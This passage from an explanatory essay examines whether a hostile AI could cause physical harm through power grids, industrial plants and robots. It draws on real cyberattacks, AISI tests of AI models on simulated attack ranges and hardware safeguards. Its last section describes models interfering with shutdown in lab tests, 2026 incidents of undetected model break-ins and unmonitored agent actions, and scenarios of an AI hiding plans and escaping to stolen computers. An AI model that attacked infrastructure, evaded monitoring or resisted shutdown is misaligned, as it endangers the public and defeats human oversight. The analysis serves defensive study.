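Steckler granted his imagined AI total control of the power grid and still expected it to lose to an army. No publicly known attack has captured a whole national grid, but hackers have blacked out parts of Ukraine, wrecked machines in an Iranian plant that had no internet connection, and opened a floodgate at a Norwegian dam. Industrial sites are a harder test of premise 3 than cars, because a single site can do enormous harm. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people without any hacking involved.

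### From the sensor to the operator's screen

A boiler that makes steam for a turbine shows how most industrial control works. Its field devices are the sensors that measure pressure, temperature and water level, and the actuators that move the fuel valve and drive the pumps. They connect to a programmable logic controller, a rugged computer that runs the same kind of control loop as an emergency braking system. The controller opens or closes the fuel valve a little at a time to keep the pressure at the value the operators set.

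The controller can do this without people, but it also sends its readings to a control room, where operators watch them on screens and can choose a new pressure or stop a pump. The software that gathers readings from many controllers and passes commands back is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A grid company may use it to supervise hundreds of substations, most of them unstaffed.

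Plants that could explode or leak poison usually have a separate safety system with its own sensors, controllers and valves. If the pressure passes a set limit, for example, the system cuts off the fuel regardless of what the main controller is doing. In electrical substations, protection relays do a similar job by opening a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when they detect a dangerous current. Modern safety systems and relays are computers, so an intruder might be able to alter them. But many plants also have purely mechanical safeguards, such as spring-loaded relief valves.

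What an intruder can do depends on which of these parts they reach. From the operator's screen, they can give only the commands an operator could. If they rewrite the controller's program, they can also make it ignore the operators and send false readings to the screens. To blow up the boiler, they would normally have to defeat the safety system as well.

### Why an office password does not move a turbine

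Most intrusions begin on office computers, where people open emails and reuse passwords. An intruder there can steal or erase files, but companies usually put a firewall between the office network and the industrial one, and let staff cross it only through a few closely controlled computers.

An intruder who reaches the controllers still needs to know how the plant works. The controller's program may refer to a valve only by a number. The intruder has to find out which valve that is, what it does in this plant, and how quickly the operators and the safety system will react when it closes. Two plants from the same builder may differ after years of repairs. Stopping a plant takes much less of this knowledge than damaging it, because controllers have a stop command and engineers design most processes to shut down safely.

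In 2014, Germany's federal cybersecurity office described an attack on a steelworks. The intruders entered through the office network and moved on to the production network, where so many controls failed that staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly. The furnace was heavily damaged. The agency noted that the attackers knew a lot about industrial controls and steel production as well as computers.

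A large Polish heat and power plant, which supplies almost half a million customers, was luckier. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to cyberattacks, found that intruders were active in the company's network from March 2025. They took screenshots, opened machines with "scada" in their names and, in July, copied the database of user accounts for the whole organisation. On 29 December somebody, possibly the same group, tried to erase the company's servers and workstations, but security software blocked the attempt. The attackers had some of the most powerful accounts in the company, but their sabotage targeted data, and the plant kept supplying heat.

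### Attacks and tests that reached the machinery

The best-known cases from the decade after 2007 had very different outcomes.

| Case | What the attackers reached | What physically happened | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora test, United States, 2007 | The relay that controlled a generator's circuit breaker | A 27-tonne diesel generator shook itself to pieces | It was an experiment on one machine |
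| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | The controllers of uranium centrifuges | About 1,000 centrifuges probably broke | The code acted only on one type of installation, and Iran replaced the machines |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Operators' screens at three power companies | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | Staff drove to substations and closed the breakers by hand |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | A substation near Kyiv | Part of the city lost power for about an hour | Staff again restored power by hand |
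| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | The safety system of a petrochemical plant | The plant shut down | A mistake in the attackers' code triggered the safety system |

In the Aurora test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a generator using only software. A generator has to spin in step with the grid. If a breaker disconnects it for a moment, it drifts out of step, and when the breaker closes again, the grid forces it abruptly back into step. After several such jolts, the machine was smoking and useless. The breaker exerted very little force, and the destructive energy came from the grid. A measure of actuator authority can therefore be misleading if it counts only the device that software moves and not what that device connects.

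Most experts believe that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet. The plant at Natanz had no internet connection, so the code probably entered on USB sticks carried by people who did not know it was there. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while replaying earlier, normal readings to the control room. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the program on similar centrifuges at its own nuclear site, so even two states with first-rate hackers seem to have needed real machines to learn how the centrifuges would respond.

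*Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), like *Memetic Judo #2*, answers people who would just turn the computer off. It argues that ordinary drones and cyberweapons would be enough for an AI to take over, without exotic inventions. In its scenario, AI systems already run most of the economy, and the experts monitoring them see false data, as the technicians at Natanz did. The comparison is fair for a single plant whose readings all pass through the same controllers. But the Iranians could still count their broken centrifuges, and international inspectors noticed that large numbers were being removed. To fool a whole society, an AI would have to falsify many independent sources and also keep people from looking at the machines themselves.

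In 2015, attackers who had spent months in the networks of Ukrainian power companies took over operators' computers. The operators watched the cursor move across their screens as the attackers opened one breaker after another. The attackers also damaged the devices that carried remote commands to the substations and flooded a telephone line so that customers could not report the outage. The companies restored power within hours but had to run many substations by hand for months. They could do this because they still had staff who knew how, but a more automated company might not have such staff.

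The 2016 attack opened the breakers automatically. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the blackout was meant to be only the first stage. The attackers also tried to disable protection relays, apparently so that staff would damage equipment by restoring power to unprotected lines, but an error in the code prevented this. If Slowik is right, restoring power by hand worked in Kyiv partly through luck.

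Triton is the most worrying of these cases because it targeted a safety system, whose only purpose is to prevent disasters. With control of that system, the attackers could have driven the main process into a dangerous state with nothing to stop it. Staff had left a key switch on the safety controllers in the position that allows reprogramming. American prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute. Nobody died in any of the attacks in the table, but the plant escaped disaster in 2017 only because the attackers made a programming mistake that more careful attackers would have avoided.

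Hackers can sometimes take over machinery without a state's resources. On 7 April 2025, hackers gained full control of a floodgate at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and opened it. According to Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025), 500 litres of water a second flowed out for four hours before anyone stopped it, a total of 7,200 cubic metres, or about three Olympic swimming pools. Water Power Magazine explains that nobody was hurt because the water was well below flood capacity and the dam mainly serves fish farming. The Record's *Norway police believe pro-Russian hackers were behind April dam sabotage* presents the Russian connection as a suspicion.

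### Poland, 29 December 2025

On the same winter morning as the blocked attempt on the large Polish plant, with snowstorms and low temperatures across the country, attackers damaged equipment at the substations of at least 30 wind and solar farms. Their main targets were the controllers that pass readings and commands between a farm and the grid company. The farms kept generating electricity, but *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that the grid company could no longer monitor or control the sites.

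The attackers had few defenses to get past. CERT Polska reports that the devices guarding the substations accepted logins from the internet without two-factor authentication, and that many controllers still had their default passwords. Some controllers could check the digital signature on new software, but nobody had turned the feature on. Corrupted software then made these controllers restart endlessly. CERT Polska thinks the attackers could also have interrupted generation, but found that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped at once.

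One attack did reach a turbine. CERT Polska (2026) disclosed it only in August, after an investigation of more than three months. The target was a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs the route:

1. The attackers broke into a wind farm and took over a mobile router there.
2. The router belonged to a private mobile network that the local grid company used to talk to its substations. Because of a configuration error, devices on this network could also contact each other.
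3. From the wind farm, the attackers found a controller at the heating plant that still had its original password, and used it to enter the plant's industrial network.
4. They studied the network for about a week, including on Christmas Day.
5. On 29 December they stopped several controllers and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the system that prepares its water shut down at about 7 a.m.

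About half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network, the staff began repairs. They reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The staff first thought a contractor had made a mistake, because maintenance was under way. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about other attacks. As with the braking car on the motorway, the physical event looked the same whether the cause was a mistake or sabotage.

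The attackers seem to have relied on the stop command, which requires little knowledge of the process, and they did not break the turbine. The plant's main firewall kept them out, but they got in through a network that its owners had treated as private. This route is more troubling than the result, because CERT Polska found the same configuration error to be common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad.

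Investigators still disagree about who did it. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos point, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

### What AI systems can do in simulated plants

Human teams prepared all of these attacks, taking anywhere from a week to years. Such attacks are rare partly because they need skilled labour, which AI systems could supply. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to complete a whole attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past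 earlier projections*.

In April 2026 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the office range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI warned against reading much into the failure because the model got stuck on the range's ordinary computers and never properly attempted the industrial part.

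The warning was justified. AISI then received a later version of the same model, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the new results:

| Model | Office network (32 steps) | Industrial system (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate is 30%, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). At a real plant, though, a failed attempt may alert the staff, who can change the passwords and block the route the attacker used.

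The ranges are easier than a well-defended plant in several ways. The networks are small and contain known weaknesses, and the model starts with access to them. Nobody is defending them, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. A real plant also depends on process knowledge found only in its own drawings and its engineers' heads. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, supports this caution. OpenAI's newest model averaged a 100% success rate in Irregular's individual network attack challenges but only 52% in those that required evading detection, hardly better than its predecessor. It did not break into any fully hardened target.

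But many real plants are not fully hardened. The Polish substations, with their factory-set passwords and no second login check, look more like AISI's ranges than like Irregular's hardest targets. Security software, which the ranges leave out, protected the large heating plant. The simulated results are probably a poor guide to attacks on a well-run nuclear power station and a better one to attacks on small wind farms and waterworks.

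Companies that run their own models can refuse requests and ban users, but they lose that control with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. One full attempt at a range cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2. The American standards agency NIST has since tested Kimi K3, a newer open model, on the office range, which it finished in one attempt out of ten. That test didn't directly measure skill at attacking industrial systems, but a route into a plant often begins with ordinary computers, where the earlier Mythos Preview got stuck.

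Cheap AI labour would mainly increase N, the number of machines an attacker reaches. Plants differ more from each other than cars of the same model do, so human attackers have had to study them one at a time. A large number of AI agents could study thousands at once. They would still need to learn what each valve does, which may require an engineer's help if a plant keeps its drawings offline.

### How two broken lines can black out a city

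Power grids can fail in a cascade, in which one failure causes others. Suppose five identical lines bring electricity into a city. Each can carry 100 megawatts and is carrying 70, so the city uses 350. If one line fails, the other four carry 87.5 megawatts each, which is within their limits. If a second fails, the remaining three would have to carry about 117 each. This overloads them, their protection relays disconnect them, and the whole city loses power, although only two lines were faulty to begin with.

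Grid companies plan for the loss of any single large line or power station, because two independent failures rarely happen at the same moment. An attacker can disable several lines at once and do it on an afternoon of high demand.

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, described two properties that make such accidents hard to prevent. The parts of the system affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and they are so tightly coupled that there is no time to work out what is happening. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects AI agents to make both problems worse, because companies are adding unpredictable and very fast software to already complex systems. He thinks many of the resulting incidents will be costly but fall far short of a national catastrophe.

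Early in the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a software bug silenced the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio. Over the next hour and a half, three of its high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down, and the operators did not realise how serious this was. Electricity shifted to smaller lines, which overloaded, and shortly after 4 p.m. the blackout spread across eight American states and Ontario within minutes. More than 500 generating units shut down, and about 50 million people lost power.

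A joint American and Canadian investigation concluded that the operators could have prevented the cascade by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time. The blackout eventually cut off more than 60,000 megawatts. Much like the first officer of the Lion Air flight, the operators had the means to stop it but lacked the information. An intruder who falsified the readings, as Stuxnet did, could deliberately put operators in the same position.

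The inequality H ≤ N × h × T puts H near zero for the 2003 blackout because it leaves out knock-on effects. But Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell found in *Lights Out* (2012) that about 90 more people died in New York City during the blackout than would normally be expected, an increase of 28%. Most of these deaths were from illness rather than accidents, so doctors may not have connected them with the power cut.

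New York had about eight million inhabitants, and most lost power for roughly a day, so the blackout killed about 11 people per million. If 50 million people lost power for a week and died at the same daily rate, around 4,000 would die. The true number would probably be much higher, because a seventh day without power, when hospital generators have run out of fuel, is far more dangerous than the first. We can't estimate how much higher from one hot day in one city.

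The length of an outage therefore matters more than the number of breakers an attacker opens. In the 2003 blackout, protection relays disconnected lines and generators before they were damaged, so most people had electricity again within about two days. An attacker who wanted a months-long outage would have to destroy equipment that is hard to replace, above all the largest transformers, which can take two years or more to order and install. Software wrecked a generator in the Aurora test, and the 2016 attack in Ukraine may have been an attempt at something similar on a working grid. No known cyberattack has destroyed enough of a grid to keep a city without power for weeks.

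A hostile AI with hidden access to a grid might prefer threatening the grid to attacking it. This threat would be harder to defy than a threat to crash cars, because people can leave their cars parked but cannot do without electricity for long. However, it would be difficult to sustain. The AI would probably have to cause a blackout first to be believed, and engineers would then start looking for how it got in and sending crews to operate the substations by hand.

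## Physical limits that software cannot override

A physical limit comes from the hardware and holds whatever the software commands. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve on a boiler opens when the steam pushes harder than the spring. The valve contains no computer, so an intruder who has rewritten every program in the plant still can't hold it shut. A limit written in code is weaker, as Miller and Valasek showed when they got around the Jeep's restriction on steering at speed.

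Physical limits can lower any of the three quantities on the right of the inequality H ≤ N × h × T. A data diode limits N, the number of machines an attacker reaches. It is a one-way connection with a light source only on the plant's side and a light sensor on the office side, so readings can leave the plant but commands cannot enter.

A slip clutch limits h, the harm one machine can do per unit of time, by limiting force. Springs press two discs together inside a robot's joint, and the discs slip when the motor twists too hard. If the clutch slips at 20 newton-metres and the arm is half a metre long, the hand can push steadily with at most 40 newtons (20 ÷ 0.5), about the weight of a four-kilogram bag. Low gearing can cap a robot's speed, and a metal stop can cap how far its arm swings.

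The handle of a lawnmower limits T, the time a machine runs before something stops it. The user has to hold the handle down to keep the blade turning, and American safety rules require the blade to stop within three seconds after the user lets go.

People can defeat all of these devices. In the Triton attack, staff had left a key switch in the position that allowed reprogramming. German accident insurers estimated in 2006 that workers at least sometimes bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, usually because the devices slowed them down. An AI could get around a physical limit by persuading a technician to tie down a handle.

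### The Therac-25 overdoses

The best-known evidence for hardware interlocks comes from the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited installed 11 of them in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the machines gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of the six died from the overdoses or their complications.

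The danger came from combining X-ray and electron treatment in one machine. For X-rays, the electron beam strikes a metal target and the resulting rays pass through a filter that absorbs most of them, so the beam needs about 100 times as much current as in electron treatment. A turntable moves the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the beam is at X-ray strength while the turntable is not in the X-ray position, the patient gets far too much radiation.

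On the earlier Therac-20, mechanical interlocks and independent circuits prevented this. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that AECL replaced many of these interlocks with software checks on the Therac-25. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave a probability of four in a billion that the computer would select the wrong type of treatment, without justifying the number.

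On 21 March 1986, a man came to a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, for 180 rads of electron treatment on his back (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The accident happened in these steps:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit and noticed the mistake only after filling in the rest of the screen. By then the program had begun to set its magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
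2. She corrected the entry to "e" within that time. One part of the program registered the change and moved the turntable to the electron position, but the part that set the beam had already read the old entry and did not check it again.
3. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she switched it on.
4. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescribed one, because so much radiation had overwhelmed its sensors.
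5. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to proceed. The beam hit the patient again as he was trying to get up.

The patient was alone in a shielded room, with the intercom broken and the operator's video screen unplugged, and he had to pound on the door to get out. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and one reportedly said the machine could not overdose anyone. The centre put it back into use, and on 11 April the same sequence of keys led to a fatal overdose of a second patient. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will, which took practice because it appeared only when they typed fast enough.

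AECL planned changes after the Tyler accidents but had not yet installed them when a different error caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position, and zero meant that no check was necessary. The counter could not go above 255, so every 256th time the program added one, it returned to zero. An operator pressed a button at that moment, and the program skipped the check. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

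### The same error on the older machine

The Therac-20 also contained the software error behind the Tyler deaths. Students at the University of Chicago trained on one, and whenever a new class started, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week. This had been an unexplained nuisance for years when Frank Borger, the centre's physicist, heard about Tyler and found that beginners were triggering the error by editing their entries in unusual ways. Leveson and Turner report that the machine's protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on.

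This is about as close as accidents come to a controlled experiment, since similar software injured people on one machine and blew fuses on the other. It shows that an interlock can protect people from an undiscovered software error. The same should hold for malicious code meant to produce the same dangerous state, because an interlock works the same way whatever the reason for a command.

After the Yakima accident, American regulators insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that detects unsafe radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse, which limits T.

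The Therac-25 lesson applies less well to machines with more varied jobs. Its beam should never fire at X-ray strength with the turntable out of place, so engineers could block that combination without losing anything useful. But an aircraft sometimes needs to pitch down steeply, and a robot cook needs to pick up knives, so an interlock that blocked those movements would also block legitimate work. Leveson and Turner add that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements rather than coding errors. The 737 MAX is a later example, because MCAS did largely what Boeing had specified.

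They also warn against blaming the accidents on one cause. AECL tested its software poorly and did not follow up early complaints, and better interlocks would not have corrected either habit. Hardware backups are also less independent than they may look. Leveson writes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective for *Computer* magazine, that software often controls the backups still in use. An intruder who reaches that software could switch off the protection too.

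### RAND's plan for safer robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, the September 2025 RAND paper by Vermeer and colleagues, applies similar ideas to robots, including self-driving cars and drones. It warns that a single malicious update, or a flaw common to many models, could turn millions of robots against the people around them. The attacker might be a criminal, a terrorist group, a hostile state or an AI system acting on its own. The paper compares a hijacked robot to a disloyal employee because it is already inside the home or factory when the attack begins.

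The worst cases involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. In the paper's main scenario, an attack on oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach would cause fire, explosions and the release of toxic chemicals, endangering about a million people who live or work nearby. Driverless locomotives would block the railways to the ports. The United States would lose a large part of its oil refining and the use of ports that handle a third of its container traffic. Repairs could be slow if robots had taken over so much of the work that few trained people remained.

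Vermeer and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is or explain how the robots would obtain explosives. Someone would probably have to supply them, so the scenario combines seized machines with human help.

They propose a pyramid of safeguards with three layers. At the base, engineers design robots to be safe around people and to go somewhere harmless when they fail. The middle layer is security against hacking and physical tampering. At the top are laws, including manufacturer liability, compulsory standards and bans on the most dangerous combinations of abilities.

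Under the principle of least functionality, borrowed from cybersecurity, a machine should have only the features its job requires. A robot that never handles objects should have no hands, and one that does simple work should not carry a computer powerful enough to run an AGI. These limits matter more if robots improve after people buy them, because new software may quickly make a robot with strong motors more dangerous. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on the risks of AI in physical machines, predicts that better software will rapidly advance robots' abilities.

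The paper lists nine example policies. Four of them show how differently the proposals would affect the ceiling on harm.

| Proposal | Quantity it mainly reduces | How |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed, range of motion and torque (twisting force) | h | Each robot can do less damage per minute |
| Software updates only by cable, at authorised charging stations | N | Malicious code cannot reach every robot at once |
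| No AGI in robot controllers | h | A hijacked robot can perform fewer kinds of harmful task without outside guidance |
| Receivers for a wireless safe-shutdown signal | T | The authorities can end an attack sooner |

### How well the proposals would work

The limits on speed and torque most resemble the Therac-20's interlocks, provided that manufacturers build them into motors, gears and clutches. They are also relatively easy to check, since an inspector can pull on a robot's arm with a force gauge. But they make robots less useful. Companies want humanoid robots because one machine might stack shelves in the morning and unload lorries in the afternoon, and unloading lorries takes enough strength to hurt someone. Vermeer and colleagues doubt that any broad restriction on robots' abilities would be free of economic costs.

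Allowing updates only by cable would slow an attack, but it would do less to limit how many robots the attack eventually reached. Suppose a million robots each charge once a day, at evenly spread times, and a malicious update gets into the charging stations. If engineers discover it after two hours, about 83,000 robots have installed it (1,000,000 × 2/24). With wireless updates, nearly all of them might have installed it by then. But malicious code that stayed inactive for two days would reach the whole fleet by cable too. The RAND paper argues that charging stations would also deliver urgent security fixes, though more slowly than radio would.

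A ban on AGI in controllers would be hard to enforce because there is no agreed test for whether a program is AGI. Vermeer and colleagues would allow narrower programs for navigation and particular tasks, but a company could describe a very capable program as narrow. They acknowledge that builders might evade the wording of a ban, and that there may be too many robots to inspect. The ban would also do little by itself, since an AGI in a data centre could control a robot over a good wireless connection. That is presumably one reason they also propose banning wireless reception except from authorised sources.

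There is a case for caution even without a hostile AI. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and King's College London tested popular language models as robot controllers and found that they could behave in unsafe and discriminatory ways. The Robot Report quotes one of the researchers, Rumaisa Azeem, as saying that any AI directing a robot around vulnerable people should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device. Her argument supports not giving such models sole control of robots now, but it would weaken if later models passed the tests.

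One problem with the shutdown receiver is that anyone who can send the signal can stop the robots, so the receiver lowers T for one kind of attack but raises N for another. The man in Austin who disabled more than 100 cars used devices that the dealer had installed for that purpose. In August 2023, people in north-western Poland stopped about 20 trains by broadcasting the railway's emergency stop signal, an unencrypted series of three tones. Nobody was hurt, but a false signal that stopped every robot in a hospital could be more serious. Encryption would help, and separate keys for each manufacturer or region would limit how many robots someone could stop with one stolen key.

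Hostile software cannot override a receiver that cuts power to the motors directly, but a drone without power crashes, and a humanoid may fall on somebody. Vermeer and colleagues therefore want a robot to avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, then go to a safe place to wait for repair. Doing this depends on the software that the intruder has taken over. A physical power cutoff can work for a wheeled robot that simply stops, but a flying or walking robot may need a second, independent computer to bring it down safely.

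### Security flaws in robots on sale

In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a serious flaw in four robot models from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer of humanoids and robot dogs. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot through the function that connects it to wifi. The robots authenticated users, but they all relied on the same built-in encryption keys, which Makris had already published. Restricting updates to a cable would not have prevented this attack, because it did not use the update system.

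The four models were all vulnerable because they share software, as *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) records in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. An infected robot could also look for others nearby and infect them. Makris and Finisterre told Unitree about the flaw in May, but the company stopped answering in July. After they disclosed the flaw publicly, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes.

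Makris and Finisterre also worked with Víctor Mayoral-Vilches on *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which found that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent sensor data to remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. A longer study, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), describes another program on the G1 that manages updates and receives commands over the internet. Whoever controls the servers it connects to might therefore reach far more robots than an attacker with a Bluetooth transmitter. Yet Mayoral-Vilches and his colleagues call the G1's security design the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot.

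On 28 August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that the researcher Olivier Laflamme had found two more ways to take over the educational version of the G1, both of which give an attacker control of the computer that runs the robot's motors. Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) adds that he reproduced the flaws on four robots but tested whether an attack could spread between robots on only two, in the same room. In July, Unitree partly blocked one of the attacks by correcting its cloud service. It had prepared patches for most of the other problems, but it was unclear whether customers could install them yet.

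Bluetooth's short range is a physical limit on N. An infection spreads widely only if each infected robot passes it on to at least one other on average. If that average, R, is below one, a single infected robot leads to about 1/(1 − R) infections in total, including itself. That is two infections if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. R might be low for robots scattered across separate homes, but it would not be low for dozens working in one warehouse.

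Factory robots have similar weaknesses. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes a 2026 flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, in the software of Universal Robots arms, which work beside people without a cage. An attacker needs access to the robot's network, which a factory's firewall should shield from the open internet. The manufacturer has released a fix, and nobody was known to have exploited the flaw when it was disclosed. If an attacker did get in, an arm's force limit would protect workers only if the hacked system could not change it.

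We cannot tell from these cases how insecure the average robot is. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers often choose Unitree's machines because they are cheap and easy to buy. Some of its competitors may therefore simply have had less scrutiny. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of robot dogs, finds that security varies greatly between manufacturers and treats Boston Dynamics' Spot as a benchmark for good practice. It also mentions significant flaws in a model that armed forces use to guard perimeters.

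### One hacked controller in three machines

Suppose an intruder fully controls the same small computer in three machines: a robot vacuum cleaner, a care robot whose gears keep it slow, and a humanoid with no special limits. The weights and speeds below are illustrative.

| | Robot vacuum | Speed-limited care robot | Unrestricted humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and top speed | 4 kg, 0.3 m/s | 80 kg, 0.5 m/s | 60 kg, 3 m/s |
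| Kinetic energy (½mv²) | 0.18 joules | 10 joules | 270 joules |
| Arms and hands | None | Slow, but able to lift a person | Fast, and able to use tools |
| Worst likely physical harm | Somebody trips over it | It drops or traps a patient | It attacks people, starts fires or sabotages equipment |

The vacuum has by far the lowest h, so even a very large N would result in few injuries. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders control other people's vacuum cleaners. If the vacuum has a camera or microphone, spying is a greater danger than injury.

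The care robot's speed limit works well for anyone who can walk away, since people usually walk faster than one metre per second, but it does much less for a patient who cannot get out of bed. The designers cannot make the arms weak either, because lifting an 80-kilogram person takes about 800 newtons of force. The intruder could hurt the patient just by making the robot let go. A brake that locks when the motor loses power and a damper that limits how fast the arms can descend would protect the patient better than a cap on driving speed. The RAND paper suggests limiting such robots' grip strength and range of motion, and says robots that work closely with vulnerable people may need extra rules.

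The humanoid moves with 1,500 times the kinetic energy of the robot vacuum, but its hands matter more. In *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, Koetsier (2026) reports a test in which a hacked robot stabbed a mock human hand. A robot without arms could not have done this, however capable its software.

The humanoid could also use its hands to remove the physical limits on other machines. It could plug a cable into an isolated controller, turn a key switch to the programming position or tie down a handle that a person is supposed to hold. Engineers who rely on such devices have assumed that only people could do these things, so an outsider would need an accomplice inside the building, but an outsider could instead use a hacked humanoid that does maintenance work there.

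## Whether a dangerous AI system could be disconnected

Interlocks and slip clutches limit what a hijacked machine can do, but somebody still has to end the hijacking. Premise 5 of the sceptics' argument is that humans can do this by disconnecting the AI, and that the resulting losses would be bearable. Disconnecting the AI can mean stopping the computers that run the model, stopping the machines it controls, or cutting the network between them.

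| What people stop | Who can do it | How fast | What it costs | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The computers that run the model | The developer, or the owner of the data centre | Minutes, if they know which servers to stop | Every customer loses the model | Copies elsewhere, and hostile code already inside machines |
| The machines it commands | Drivers, operators and staff on site | Seconds for one machine, days if crews must visit thousands | Whatever service the machines provide | The AI, which can look for other machines |
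| The network between them | Network engineers, telecoms companies, governments | Minutes for one site, longer for a country | Everything else that uses the same connection | The AI in its data centre, and machines that work offline |

Cutting grid power to a data centre is a slow way to stop a large model, because batteries take over at once and diesel generators typically have fuel for a day or more. A developer can act faster by shutting down the programs that run the model, though it has to do this in every data centre that hosts a copy.

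What a machine does when its commands stop depends on how engineers designed it. A boiler's fuel valve usually has a spring that closes it when the signal is lost, while a cooling-water valve may have one that opens it. Some machines cause problems if they simply stop. An airliner in the air has to keep flying, and robotaxis that stopped in the road blocked traffic in San Francisco and Wuhan.

Governments have cut whole countries off from the internet. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to shut down, and most of the country's connections disappeared in under half an hour. The protests continued during the shutdown, which lasted five days and, according to the OECD, directly cost about $90 million.

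Disconnecting a single plant is often the least disruptive option, because the plant can keep working if its staff know how to run it by hand, as Ukrainian grid crews did. But if a malicious update has already reached the plant's controllers, disconnecting the plant or shutting down a distant data centre won't remove it. Engineers would have to clean or switch off the affected machines.

### How a shutdown could fail

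In 2023 officials at the British Foreign Office asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug AI if it became too dangerous. He answered with six properties that make a system hard to unplug, a condition he calls "un-unpluggability". A system can be hard to unplug without having all six. It may gain power too fast for anyone to react, or without anyone noticing the gain or the harm it will lead to. It may have spare copies, be able to defend itself, or spread on its own. People may also depend on it too much to give it up.

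Engineers deliberately build in some of these properties. A good online service keeps working when one data centre fails, so anyone trying to shut it down has to stop it in every data centre that runs it. In some laboratory tests, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

The clearest evidence of late detection comes from incidents in 2026. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to look. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they happened but had generally checked only a sample of its evaluation records afterwards. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI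 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a smarter-than-human AI to hide its plans until it can escape. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they suggest that it might run smaller copies of itself on stolen computers or find refuge in a rogue state's data centre. By the time its operators noticed, shutting down the original would no longer be enough.

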